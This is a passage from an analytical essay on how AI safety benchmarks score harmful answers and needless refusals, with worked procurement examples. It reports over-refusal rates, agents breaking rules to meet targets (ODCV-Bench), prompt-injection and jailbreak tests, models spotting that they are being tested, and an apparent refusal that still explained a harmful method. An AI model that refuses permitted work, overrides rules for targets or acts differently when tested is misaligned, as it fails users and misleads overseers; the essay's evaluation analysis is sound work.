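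Recent AI benchmarks nevertheless use this kind of arithmetic again. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models help with dangerous science. Its score multiplies the severity of the question, from 1 to 5, by the sum of two ratings of the answer, each from 1 to 4, and divides by 8. A refusal scores zero. An answer with top ratings on a level 3 question, which concerns serious harm to individuals, scores 3. An answer rated 2 and 2 on a level 5 question, which concerns a catastrophe, scores 2.5. The formula weights a catastrophe only five thirds as heavily as serious harm to individuals. If a catastrophe were ten times as bad, the second answer would be much worse than the first, despite its lower score.

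Averages also hide severity. *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, has an AI model rate the potential harm of each prompt from 0 to 10, where 4 to 6 means irreversible but not lethal and 7 or more means lethal or catastrophic. It proposes average harm severity as a way to compare models. One catastrophic case rated 10 and one harmless case rated 0 average 5, the same as two irreversible injuries rated 5. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) scores each medical answer by its worst harm instead of adding the harms up, because severity is "ordinal, not additive". But its headline results are still averages over three AI judges and 200 questions. All six models averaged between 1.24 and 1.43 on a scale of 0 to 5, although two of the three medically trained models mentioned high-risk drugs less and made more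 overconfident claims than the general models they were paired with.

### Who should set the weights

The solution to the ordinal problem is to make the weights explicit, and someone has to take responsibility for them. For their test with teenagers, Yu and colleagues started from four levels in an established mental-health assessment and had experts convert them into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. A reader can at least see that a case at the top level counts ten times as much as one two levels below, and can object. Yu and colleagues also want benchmark developers to state whose values a judgement of harm reflects. When demographic groups consistently disagree about how harmful something is, they treat the disagreement as information that an average would remove.

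A buyer has a good claim to set weights for the people it serves. The same answer can be harmless to one user and dangerous to another, which is why *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates the likelihood of harm for a particular user separately from its severity. Advice to take on a large debt, for example, is far riskier for someone with no income. A university buying a model for its students knows more about them than any benchmark developer does. Its claim is weaker for harms from weapons, since most of the victims would have no connection with the university. A regulator can speak for them, but would have to defend its weights in public.

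One argument for leaving severity out of the score is that the developer of a benchmark has the weakest claim to judge it, because the developer neither uses the product nor answers to the people the product might harm. Another is that people agree more readily on whether an answer breaks a rule than on finer gradations. When nine reviewers marked the same 40 answers for Maple and colleagues, their agreement was 0.88 on the final verdict, where 1 is perfect, but 0.54 on legitimization and 0.63 on enablement. Those two scales don't measure severity, but they involve the same kind of graded judgement. In Doshi's study, the AI judges agreed fairly well on the severity of advice about doses and emergencies, but poorly in the two categories that required clinical judgement.

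Asking raters more specific questions can improve their agreement. In the study by Li and colleagues, agreement among three experts was only 0.57 when they gave each answer a single rating for harmfulness, but 0.81 when they rated how usable the instructions were and 0.77 when they rated how much the answer added to public knowledge. Each answer took them almost an hour and a half, so few testers could do this for thousands of answers. Three AI models set the severity of the test questions by majority vote, and human experts decided only the unclear cases.

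There is a reasonable case for using a plain count to record what the judge found, but not to measure risk. In *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, Rozell (2015) prefers either a simple calculation with real quantities or open expert judgement to a scoring system that makes subjective choices look objective. For most AI harms, the real quantities do not exist yet, so people have to use judgement, and they can do that only if the tester publishes the violations by category.

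## Counting harmful answers and needless refusals in one figure

All the violations counted so far came from requests that a chatbot should refuse or handle with care. Most of what students ask is harmless, and a chatbot can make the opposite mistake by refusing to answer it. Researchers call this over-refusal.

| | The system answers | The system refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Harmful answer | Correct refusal |
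| Harmless request | Correct answer | Needless refusal |

A test that has only harmful prompts doesn't measure needless refusals, so a program that refused every request would earn AILuminate's "Excellent" grade. More realistically, a developer might make a useful product slightly more cautious. If the change prevents even a few harmful answers, the score rises, however many harmless requests the product now refuses.

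### The price and the share behind a merged score

Suppose the university adds harmless requests to its test of systems A and B. On the harmful requests, A and B keep their overall violation rates of 3% and 2.5%.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 3% | 2.5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 4% | 20% |
| Average of the two success rates | 96.5% | 88.75% |

B scores better on harmful prompts alone, but A has a much better average. The university also needs to know how often students make harmful requests to determine which system would serve them better. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, 100,000 requests include 100 harmful ones and 99,900 harmless ones.

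| Per 100,000 requests | System A | System B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 fewer with B |
| Needless refusals | 3,996 | 19,980 | 15,984 more with B |

B is therefore the better choice only if one harmful answer is worse than about 32,000 needless refusals. Many people would accept that number of refusals to keep instructions for a nerve agent from one person who would use them, but hardly anyone would accept it to prevent the copying of a song lyric.

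The calculation works for any share of harmful requests, h, and any price, p, which is the number of needless refusals that are as bad as one harmful answer:

Cost per request = h × p × (share of harmful requests answered) + (1 − h) × (share of harmless requests refused)

For these two systems, B has the lower weighted total of harmful answers and needless refusals when p is greater than 32 × (1 − h)/h. That threshold is 32 if half of all requests are harmful, about 3,200 if 1 in 100 are, and about 320,000 if 1 in 10,000 are.

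Any score that is a weighted average of the two error rates implies a value for h, the share of requests that are harmful, and for p, the number of needless refusals that count as much as one harmful answer, even if its designer never considered either. A plain average of the two success rates gives both error rates the same weight, which is correct only if p equals (1 − h)/h. If 1 in 1,000 requests to a product is harmful, this average treats one harmful answer as equal to 999 needless refusals. If 1 in 100 is harmful, the number falls to 99. Pooling all the answers and counting the correct ones instead sets p to 1 and h to the share of test prompts that are harmful. On that measure, B would beat A only if about 97% or more of the test prompts were harmful.

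Reynolds (2026) argues in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* that combining harmful answers and needless refusals into one number fixes a weighting between them and assumes a share of unsafe requests, and that both are "design decisions, not neutral readouts". Permissive models score better when most of the test prompts are harmless, and cautious models score better when most are harmful. Reynolds allows a decision-maker to choose the weighting, the share of unsafe requests and a decision rule for a particular deployment. But this is a new use of the test that needs its own justification, and the result is not a universal score that was already in the data.

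The paper's data add little support. Three small models each answered 18 prompts. Reynolds labelled all 54 answers, and only two were refusals. The argument doesn't depend on these data, though, because it follows from the arithmetic.

Reynolds also proposes testing in pairs, where two similar prompts call for different behaviour and a model gets credit only if it handles both correctly. A system that refuses everything would then fail every pair made up of a harmful and a harmless request. This removes the worst flaw of a test with only harmful prompts. But a failed pair counts the same whether the model answered the harmful request or refused the harmless one, so the score still fixes how much each error counts relative to the other. Reynolds recommends reporting the two error rates separately, as China's tests for chatbots already do.

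### Tests of over-refusal

Researchers began to build tests of over-refusal because chatbots were refusing harmless requests that contained alarming words. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because of the word "kill". The harmless requests in XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024), one of the benchmarks in HELM Safety, are of this kind. OR-Bench followed with a much larger pool of prompts, including a harder subset called OR-Bench-Hard.

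These tests give very different refusal rates for the same model. Zhang and colleagues' *FalseReject* (2025), which introduced another test, compared eight models on five of these tests. The table shows the percentage of prompts refused by two of the models, both now old, and the average for all eight.

| | OR-Bench | XSTest | PHTest | OKTest | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.5 | 13.2 | 25.6 | 27.0 | 58.1 |
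| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.3 | 15.6 | 5.8 | 15.7 | 31.5 |
| Average of eight models | 6.2 | 12.1 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 40.7 |

Claude's refusal rate was below 13% on OR-Bench, 13% on XSTest and 58% on FalseReject. The ranking of models also changes. Claude refused less often than Llama on XSTest but more than four times as often on PHTest, so a buyer who wanted the less restrictive of the two could choose either, depending on the test.

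Much of the variation probably comes from how testers choose prompts. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) selected prompts close to the boundary between what a model answers and what it refuses. Average refusal rates were much higher on these than on the original OR-Bench pool. Rates rose sharply for Llama 2 models, while DeepSeek-R1's changed less. Difficult prompts are useful for finding weaknesses, but they overstate how often ordinary users will meet a needless refusal. If system B's 20% came from such a test, the estimate of 15,984 extra refusals could be far too high.

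Another reason for the variation is that a refusal may not come from the model. A classifier, a separate program that screens requests, can block a request before or while the model answers, and an output filter can remove the answer afterwards. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), a classifier blocked 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts sent to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. Almost three quarters of the over-refusal a user would see therefore came from the classifier, and a test of the model alone would have missed it.

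A high refusal rate is also weak evidence that a model detects danger. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology research prompts in three tiers: benign, borderline and dual-use, meaning useful for both good and harmful purposes. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.6% for three of the models to 94.9% for Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the benign prompts and 51.9% of the borderline ones, whereas a model that responded to risk would refuse borderline prompts more often.

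Even a well-measured average can hide whose requests a model refuses. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) found uneven refusals across nationalities in a small Llama model, and pointed out that bias tests can't detect this if they discard refusals before scoring. This holds whatever the cause, which may be partly innocent, since prompts about North Koreans could trigger refusals related to sanctions.

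### Both error rates in developers' system cards

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives both rates for five models. The two sets of prompts cover the same 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic tested the models through the API, which developers use to build a model into their own software, and tested four of them with the instructions used on claude.ai, its consumer product. The table converts the card's "harmless response rate" into the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer.

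| Model | Harmful answers, API | Needless refusals, API | Harmful answers, claude.ai | Needless refusals, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0% | 0.47% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 0.09% | 1.46% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.59% | 0.80% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.01% | 0.46% | 0.59% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.91% | 0.03% | | |

On the API, Fable 5.1 ranks last of the five on harmful requests and first on harmless ones. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, choosing Mythos 5 over Fable 5.1 would prevent about 2.4 harmful answers per 100,000 requests and add about 30 needless refusals. Mythos 5 is then the better choice if one harmful answer is worse than about 12 needless refusals, and most people would probably agree that it is. Between Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, the threshold is about 1,500 needless refusals, which makes the choice much harder.

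Buyers can sometimes compare models without deciding how to weigh harmful answers against needless refusals. On the API, Fable 5 has lower rates of both than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, so it scores better than they do under any weights. Economists call a change that improves one thing without worsening another a Pareto improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports one for GPT-6 Astra over GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, in a chart that plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. The chart is better evidence than a refusal rate alone, which would also rise if a model refused more of everything. This limitation applies to the figures in a separate OpenAI post, which reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

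Neither company's figures show how often its products fail in ordinary use. OpenAI built its main tests around difficult cases that its existing models handled badly, and cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Anthropic's harmless prompts seem to be much easier than those in FalseReject. Opus 5 refused 0.09% of Anthropic's prompts, but in the *Door-in-the-Face* study it refused 15.7% of FalseReject's, and a classifier blocked another 13%. A buyer can't use the cards to rank Anthropic's models against OpenAI's, because the two companies use different prompts and marking rules.

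Claude.ai's instructions also move Fable 5.1 from last place on harmful requests to a near tie for first, but they raise its needless refusals from zero to 0.34%. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, the instructions would cause about 70 needless refusals for each harmful answer they prevented. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it applies in production, so the card's over-refusal rates leave out harmless requests that those safeguards catch. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said that its safeguards would "sometimes catch harmless requests" and took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

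### A school, a hospital and a security team

A school should generally worry more about harmful answers than needless refusals, because its users are children and some answers that are acceptable for adults are harmful for them. OpenAI, for example, applies stricter limits to users under 18 on sexual content, eating disorders, emotional reliance and age-restricted goods. A test designed for adults would therefore miss some answers a school would count as harmful.

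Needless refusals still matter to a school when a pupil is asking for help. In Anthropic's tests on suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 on the API gave harmless answers to 99.3% of risky single questions and refused none of the harmless ones. In longer conversations it behaved appropriately only 60% of the time, give or take 14 points, but with claude.ai's instructions this rose to 94%. Claude.ai is open only to adults, so a school would need a product built on the API, and that product's instructions could matter more than the choice of model.

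For a hospital's clinical staff, needless refusals are usually a greater problem than harmful answers. Doctors and nurses ask about lethal doses, drug misuse and abuse injuries as part of their work, and very few of them intend harm. A refusal can delay treatment or send them to a worse source. Patients who ask about lethal doses may be at risk themselves, so a hospital could reasonably give harmful answers more weight when scoring a chatbot for patients than when scoring one for staff.

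A security team's legitimate work closely resembles an attack. Anthropic tested its models as coding agents on 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, and 61 legitimate ones, such as checking a website for vulnerabilities. It ran each request ten times.

| Model | Malicious requests refused | Legitimate requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% |
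| Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% |

Opus 5 is worst at refusing attackers and best at helping defenders. If 1 request in 1,000 were malicious, a team should prefer Opus 5 to Sonnet 5 unless helping with one malicious request is worse than failing about 400 legitimate ones. A company with a small, vetted team might accept that trade-off. A provider that sells access to anyone probably should not, because attackers would look for the most permissive product and raise the share of malicious requests.

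Developers already weigh harmful answers against needless refusals differently for different users. Anthropic built Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on one model, but removed some of the safeguards from Mythos 5 and launched it for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A single merged score can't be right for all of these groups.

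### Partial and redirected answers

The two-by-two table counts each response as either an answer or a refusal, but many responses are partly both. In one of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 declined to name a dose for injecting an illegal drug, then explained in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading flagged many responses of this kind as harmful because of the practical detail, even when they discouraged drug use. A judge that looked only for a refusal would have passed Fable 5.1's response. A nurse at a clinic for drug users might value the safety advice and object to the missing dose.

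The wording of a response can also be misleading about whether it helps with harm. When a user kept asking Mythos 5.1 for a list of supporters with invented identities, the model declined each time but described how someone could construct such a list, so what looked like a refusal gave some help with the harm. In another case, it wrote a scene for a novel about a deceptive phone call to voters, which looks like an answer, but it left out the dangerous part, the script of the call.

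How testers count partial answers can change a refusal rate considerably. In *RefusalBench*, models refused 30.2% of the biology prompts outright, but the figure rises to 47.3% when partial answers and missing responses are included. A finer scale helps only if its levels distinguish responses that differ in important ways. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses five levels, from a direct answer to a complete shutdown of the conversation. Its second level includes both answers that omit key details and refusals that offer a useful, safe alternative, although a user might find the alternative far more helpful. Reynolds separates seven outcomes, including partial compliance, safe redirection and an inability to do the task that looks like a refusal.

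A product can also redirect a request to another model. When Fable 5's safeguards take effect, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, testers measuring Fable 5's abilities disagreed about how to score these answers. Artificial Analysis included them, so its results combined those of both models. Vals AI published one set of scores that included them and another that counted every refusal as a failure. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, and the switch to the older model appeared in a separate log instead of in the response. A tester who read only the responses could have credited Fable 5 with the older model's work and recorded no refusals.

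## How judges, prompts and cut-offs shape the number

System B's safe rate of 97.5% was measured with one judge and one set of prompts. If the university replaced either, the rate could change without any change to system B, and the ranking of A and B could change too.

### Swapping judges and prompts

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, measured how large such changes can be. They chose five benchmarks that take their harm categories from the usage policies of major AI companies. They gave each benchmark's prompts to 13 open models and had each benchmark's judge mark every answer, for 25 combinations of prompt set and judge. Each model answered each prompt only once, so any disagreement between judges was about the same answer.

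On prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, the share of answers counted as unsafe ranged from 12% to 97%, depending on whose judge marked them.

| Judge taken from | What makes an answer unsafe | ForbiddenQuestions answers judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | It contains specific harmful details | 12% |
| HEx-PHI | It rates 4 or 5 out of 5 for complying with a request that breaks policy | 29% |
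| HarmEval | It raises an ethical concern | 35% |
| StrongREJECT | It doesn't refuse, and it is specific and convincing | 45% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | It gives some level of answer | 97% |

HEx-PHI, HarmEval and StrongREJECT all use the same AI model, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge, so the gap between 29% and 45% comes from their instructions and rating scales.

A model's unsafe rate had a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points when only the judge changed, and 9.9 points when only the prompts changed. These figures appear to leave out the ForbiddenQuestions judge. Including it would have made the spread between judges much larger. The evidence that judges matter more than prompts is fairly weak, since the pattern held for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call it suggestive. But both spreads are many times larger than the half-point gap between A and B.

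Of the judges compared, JailbreakBench's gave results that varied least from one set of prompts to the next, probably because it looks for specific harmful details. This consistency doesn't make it the most accurate, because such a judge could classify as safe an answer that encourages self-harm without naming a method.

The sample limits how far these numbers apply. It contains none of the leading commercial models. Four of the 13 are standard chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three are versions altered to stop them refusing, and six are versions that other developers trained further. The study also can't separate the effect of a judge's AI model from that of its instructions, except where benchmarks share one or the other.

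The format of a question can also change the score. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five models the same questions with and without multiple-choice options. On questions about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, 33.7% of answers were rated safe with the options and 53.3% without them. GPT-5.2 came first in the multiple-choice version and Claude Opus 4.6 in the open one. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge scored the open ones, so the gap may not be due to format alone. Harder prompts also lower scores. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models earned Good or Very Good on AILuminate in normal use, but every model tested did worse against jailbreaks.

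### Where judges disagree

Khan and Hadfield-Menell also ranked the 13 models under each combination, leaving out the ForbiddenQuestions judge because it marked almost everything as a failure. The models at the extremes barely moved. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two of the models altered to stop refusing were always among the four least safe. WiroAI-Finance, a model trained further on finance, moved across nine places, and another finance model and a medical one each moved across six. This is a problem for buyers, who seldom choose between a very safe model and one deliberately made unsafe. They are more likely to be comparing specialised models in the middle of the ranking.

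The disagreement also depends on the harm category. If "privacy" means the same thing in two benchmarks, both should rank models on privacy in much the same order. Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared the agreement between benchmarks on the same category with the agreement between different categories inside one benchmark. The table shows results for five of their ten categories, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

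| Harm category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Benchmarks agree well about fraud and adult content but not about privacy, where a model's position depends more on which benchmark the tester picked than on the category. Even for fraud the margin is small, so much of the agreement may reflect models that are safer across the board. Khan and Hadfield-Menell treat the analysis as exploratory, partly because they matched categories by name and the prompts under one name can differ. That difference is part of the problem for a buyer, because a summary usually shows only the category name.

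Judges disagreed most about borderline answers. A model might explain how people misuse surveillance cameras without giving steps, or refuse a request and then discuss the subject at length. Some judges count the explanation as harmful, while others do so only if it includes usable detail.

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found a similar divide when they gave six AI judges the same answers from GPT-4o-mini. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. In English, the judges' alpha on whether answers were safe was 0.60 for violence and other overt harms, but −0.04 for advice in regulated fields, such as finance, and for automated decisions, such as hiring.

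The judges still gave matching verdicts about 74% of the time on those advice and decision questions, but most of them passed nearly every answer, so they would often have matched by chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed most of the answers on the ground that a chatbot should not give such advice at all. The judges seem to disagree about the rule, and a majority vote would settle the matter in favour of the lenient judges without showing that they were right.

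These judges might agree more if they were asked something more precise than whether an answer was "safe". But they also agreed poorly (0.13) on whether an answer gave enough warnings, which is close to what AILuminate's rule on specialised advice requires a judge to check. One judge failed a Hindi translation for lacking warnings but passed the English original, which lacked them too. AILuminate's panel of judges may do better, because MLCommons trained some of those judges on answers that people had labelled under its own rules.

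### When benchmarks rank the same models differently

The five benchmarks in the MIT study were at least designed to measure similar things. Tests of AI agents cover more varied risks, and *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that four of them rank models alike. AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks to carry out. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks rules to meet a performance target. The table gives failure rates for four of the twelve models.

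| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | No result | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 was the safest on ODCV-Bench and tied for the least safe on AgentDojo. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when rankings are identical, was 0.10 across all four benchmarks. Four unrelated rankings would average 0.25, so the agreement between the benchmarks was no better than chance (p = 0.94).

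This result is less solid than it sounds. Ten of the twelve models scored zero on InjecAgent, so it could hardly rank them, and on AgentHarm, which used only 50 tasks, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 differ by a single task. The result also depends heavily on the AgentDojo scores. AgentDojo's attacks succeeded every time against three of the most capable models, while InjecAgent's never worked on the same three. Li and colleagues think that capable models follow every instruction, including the attacker's, and note that the pattern held across several of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, but a scoring error could produce the same consistency. If the AgentDojo scores were reversed, Grok would be the least safe or second least safe model on all four benchmarks, and the main contradiction would disappear. Someone should rerun AgentDojo before a buyer relies on it.

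Gringras asked how far a model's average safety score would carry over to other tests. For the main experiment, Gringras collected 60,112 answers from six models on four benchmarks, covering bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and the handling of harmful and harmless requests. The estimated coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 means that differences between models' averages would fully persist with other benchmarks and set-ups.

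That interval includes nearly everything from useless to very good, mainly because the calculation had complete data for only five models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite the work as showing "near-zero" generalizability, a stronger claim than these figures support. Gringras concludes more narrowly that a composite whose meaning is so uncertain should not be used to decide whether to deploy a model. More tests would help, but perhaps not enough, since the estimate rises only to 0.51 with twelve benchmarks and eight set-ups.

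Benchmarks can also agree for the unhelpful reason that their scores track general capability. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite a 2024 finding by Ren and colleagues that many safety scores did so closely.

### How much of a gap is chance

Suppose the university settles on one judge and one kind of prompt. The 4,000 prompts are still only a sample of what it could have asked, and another 4,000 would give slightly different results. For two systems with violation rates p₁ and p₂ on n₁ and n₂ prompts, the usual estimate of this sampling error is:

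Standard error of the difference = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

This comes to about 0.37 percentage points for the overall rates of 3.0% and 2.5%. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured difference. If the university repeated the test many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true difference.

| | Better system | Measured lead, in points | 95% interval, in points |
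|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | B | 0.5 | −0.2 to 1.2 |
| Hate speech | B | 2.5 | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Specialised advice | B | 2.0 | 0.8 to 3.2 |
| Self-harm | B | 2.5 | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Weapons | A | 5.0 | 3.0 to 7.0 |

The interval for B's overall lead includes zero, so B's first place may be noise. The gaps in weapons and the other three categories are almost certainly not noise, although each category has only a quarter of the prompts. These gaps are large, but they point in opposite directions and nearly cancel in the total. To distinguish a half-point lead from zero, the university would need about 8,200 prompts for each system instead of 4,000.

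The formula assumes that every result is independent, but A and B answered the same prompts, and a prompt that one system fails is one the other is more likely to fail too. Allowing for this usually narrows the interval. When Gringras did so for one comparison, an interval of −1.7 to 0.2 points shrank to −1.2 to −0.2 and no longer included zero. The interval for B's lead would still include zero. Given the results in each category, A and B can have failed at most 50 of the same prompts, and even then the interval would run from just below zero to about 1.0.

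The prompts may also resemble each other. Ghosh and colleagues let their suppliers write some of AILuminate's prompts as variants of an original, as long as they were not essentially the same. Ten close variants provide less information than ten unrelated prompts. In the extreme case, the university's 1,000 weapons prompts could be 100 groups of ten close variants, and a system that failed one prompt in a group would fail all ten. The interval for the weapons gap would then be about three times as wide, from −1.3 to 11.3 points, and the gap could be due to chance after all. Real prompts are unlikely to be that repetitive, but a buyer can't tell how repetitive they are from the number of prompts alone.

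None of these intervals accounts for the judge's mistakes. More prompts reduce sampling error, but a judge that misreads disclaimers will misread them at the same rate in 40,000 answers as in 4,000.

### Grade bands and moving references

Cut-offs can exaggerate small differences between systems and hide large ones. In the earlier example with a reference rate of 2%, a system with 120 violations in 12,000 answers earns Very Good, while one with 121 earns Good. A system with 359 also earns Good, although it has nearly three times as many violations as the one with 121.

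Chance affects the grade most when a system's true violation rate is near a cut-off. A system with a true rate of exactly 1% would average 120 violations per test, but most repeat tests with fresh prompts would produce between 99 and 141. It would be graded Very Good about half the time and Good the other half. Readers can't see this uncertainty from the grade alone, but they could from a published interval around the violation rate.

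Most AILuminate grades also depend on what other developers release, because the reference rate is the second-lowest violation rate among small open models. Gemma 2 9B, one of these models, has a grade of Very Good in MLCommons's English results, so its violation rate is at most half the reference rate. If another developer released a small open model as safe as Gemma and MLCommons updated the reference, the reference rate would fall by at least half, and every other system's ratio would at least double. In the university's first test, with 12,000 prompts, systems A and B each had a ratio of 0.75 and a grade of Good. The updated reference would lower both grades to Fair or below.

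The same dependence makes grades hard to compare across languages. Gemma 2 9B is graded Very Good in English but only Good in MLCommons' French results. The grades don't show whether the model is less safe in French or the French reference is stricter.

A good argument for still using a reference is that it partly corrects for the judge's false alarms. Ghosh and colleagues designed AILuminate's judge to let as few violations through as possible, so it wrongly flags many acceptable answers. They argue that the reference system suffers from the same bias, so dividing by its rate largely removes the effect on grades. But suppose a system's true violation rate is 1%, the reference's is 2%, and the judge catches every violation but also flags 1% of acceptable answers. The recorded rates are then about 2% and 3%. The true ratio of 0.5 becomes 0.67, and a system that deserved Very Good gets Good.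 False alarms push every ratio towards 1, so they understate how much better or worse a system is than the reference.

### The model and the product built on it

A score also applies to a particular configuration. MLCommons distinguishes a "bare model", which has no outside filters, from an "AI system", which may combine one or more models with filters and other safeguards. The two can differ by a full grade, as they did for Mistral Large and the smaller Ministral 8B. Instructions can affect results as much as filters do, as claude.ai's instructions did for Fable 5.1's rate of harmful answers.

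The software built around a model can lower its safety score. Developers often build products around a scaffold, software that calls the model several times and combines the results. Gringras tested three kinds. One let the model use simple tools, and another had a second copy of the model criticise each answer. Neither changed the average safe rate by more than one percentage point. The third, map-reduce, splits a task into parts, has the model answer each part separately and combines the answers. It lowered the average from 75.9% to 68.6%.

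Some changes were much larger than the average. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safe rate by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A buyer who knew only the average effect would have expected a modest decline for both. The buyer also could not have used the bare models' scores to predict how the finished products would compare.

Part of the overall decline probably comes from the test itself. When map-reduce split up a multiple-choice question, the parts usually lost the answer options, so the model was in effect answering a different question. The scaffolds were also simple versions that Gringras built for the experiment, mostly with the help of Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Leaving Opus out reduced the decline from 7.3 points to 5.6. Commercial products add search, memory and their own instructions, so their effects on scores could be larger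 or smaller.

The university should therefore test systems A and B with the filters, instructions and software its students will use. Recent models often identify a conversation as a possible test, so even a test of the exact product may not show how it will behave with students.

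## How buyers turn a safety score into a purchase

Suppose the university has tested systems A and B as its students would use them, and the results match those of its 4,000-prompt test. A has a safe rate of 97.0% and B has 97.5%, but B broke the rules on 80 weapons prompts and A on 30. The university can require every product to reach a minimum safe rate, convert the rates into points in a weighted tender, or sort a catalogue of products by safe rate.

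### Pass marks

US federal agencies often buy using a method called "lowest price technically acceptable". The agency lists its minimum requirements, rejects any offer that misses one, and takes the cheapest of the rest. If the university bought this way and required a Good grade from AILuminate, A and B would both qualify and the university would choose the cheaper one, even if the other were safer.

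A pass mark can also make a small difference decisive. If the university required a safe rate of 97.2%, B would qualify and A would not, although B's half-point lead may be due to chance. B's weapons results would not count against it under either rule unless the university also set a minimum safe rate for that category.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for US federal agencies, also uses test results to approve AI models. "We approve model families based on their passing of these evaluation sets," its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, said in FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now*. But he added that the results then go to a safety board, which considers whether a model's behaviour meets its standards.

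### Points in a weighted tender

In a weighted tender, the buyer gives each bid points for several criteria and chooses the highest total. Suppose the university allows 40 points for price, 40 for quality and 20 for safety. A costs £100,000 and B £90,000. A common formula for price is:

Price points = 40 × lowest price ÷ bidder's price

This gives A 36 points and B 40. The university's reviewers prefer A on quality and give it 36 points to B's 31. A leads by one point before the safety score is added, so the outcome depends on how the university converts the test results into the last 20 points.

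| Rule for the 20 safety points | Safety points, A | Safety points, B | Total, A | Total, B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the safe rate | 19.4 | 19.5 | 91.4 | 90.5 | A |
| Lowest violation rate ÷ bidder's violation rate | 16.7 | 20.0 | 88.7 | 91.0 | B |
| Scaled from worst bidder to best | 0.0 | 20.0 | 72.0 | 91.0 | B |

Safety hardly matters when points are proportional to the safe rate. A could make up B's lead on safety by cutting its price by about £280. A bidder would need a safe rate of 77.5% to lose as many points to B on safety as A loses on price. If all the bidders had safe rates between 95% and 99%, their safety scores would differ by at most 0.8 points, although safety has a fifth of the weight. Paruolo and colleagues found the same mismatch between stated weight and real influence in country rankings.

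The second rule treats violations the way the university treats prices. A safe rate and a violation rate contain the same information, but 97.0% looks almost identical to 97.5%, while 3.0% is a fifth higher than 2.5%. Using the violation rate instead of the safe rate therefore increases B's lead from 0.1 points to 3.3, enough to change the winner.

The third rule gives the worst bidder nothing and the best bidder everything:

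Safety points = 20 × (bidder's safe rate − lowest safe rate) ÷ (highest safe rate − lowest safe rate)

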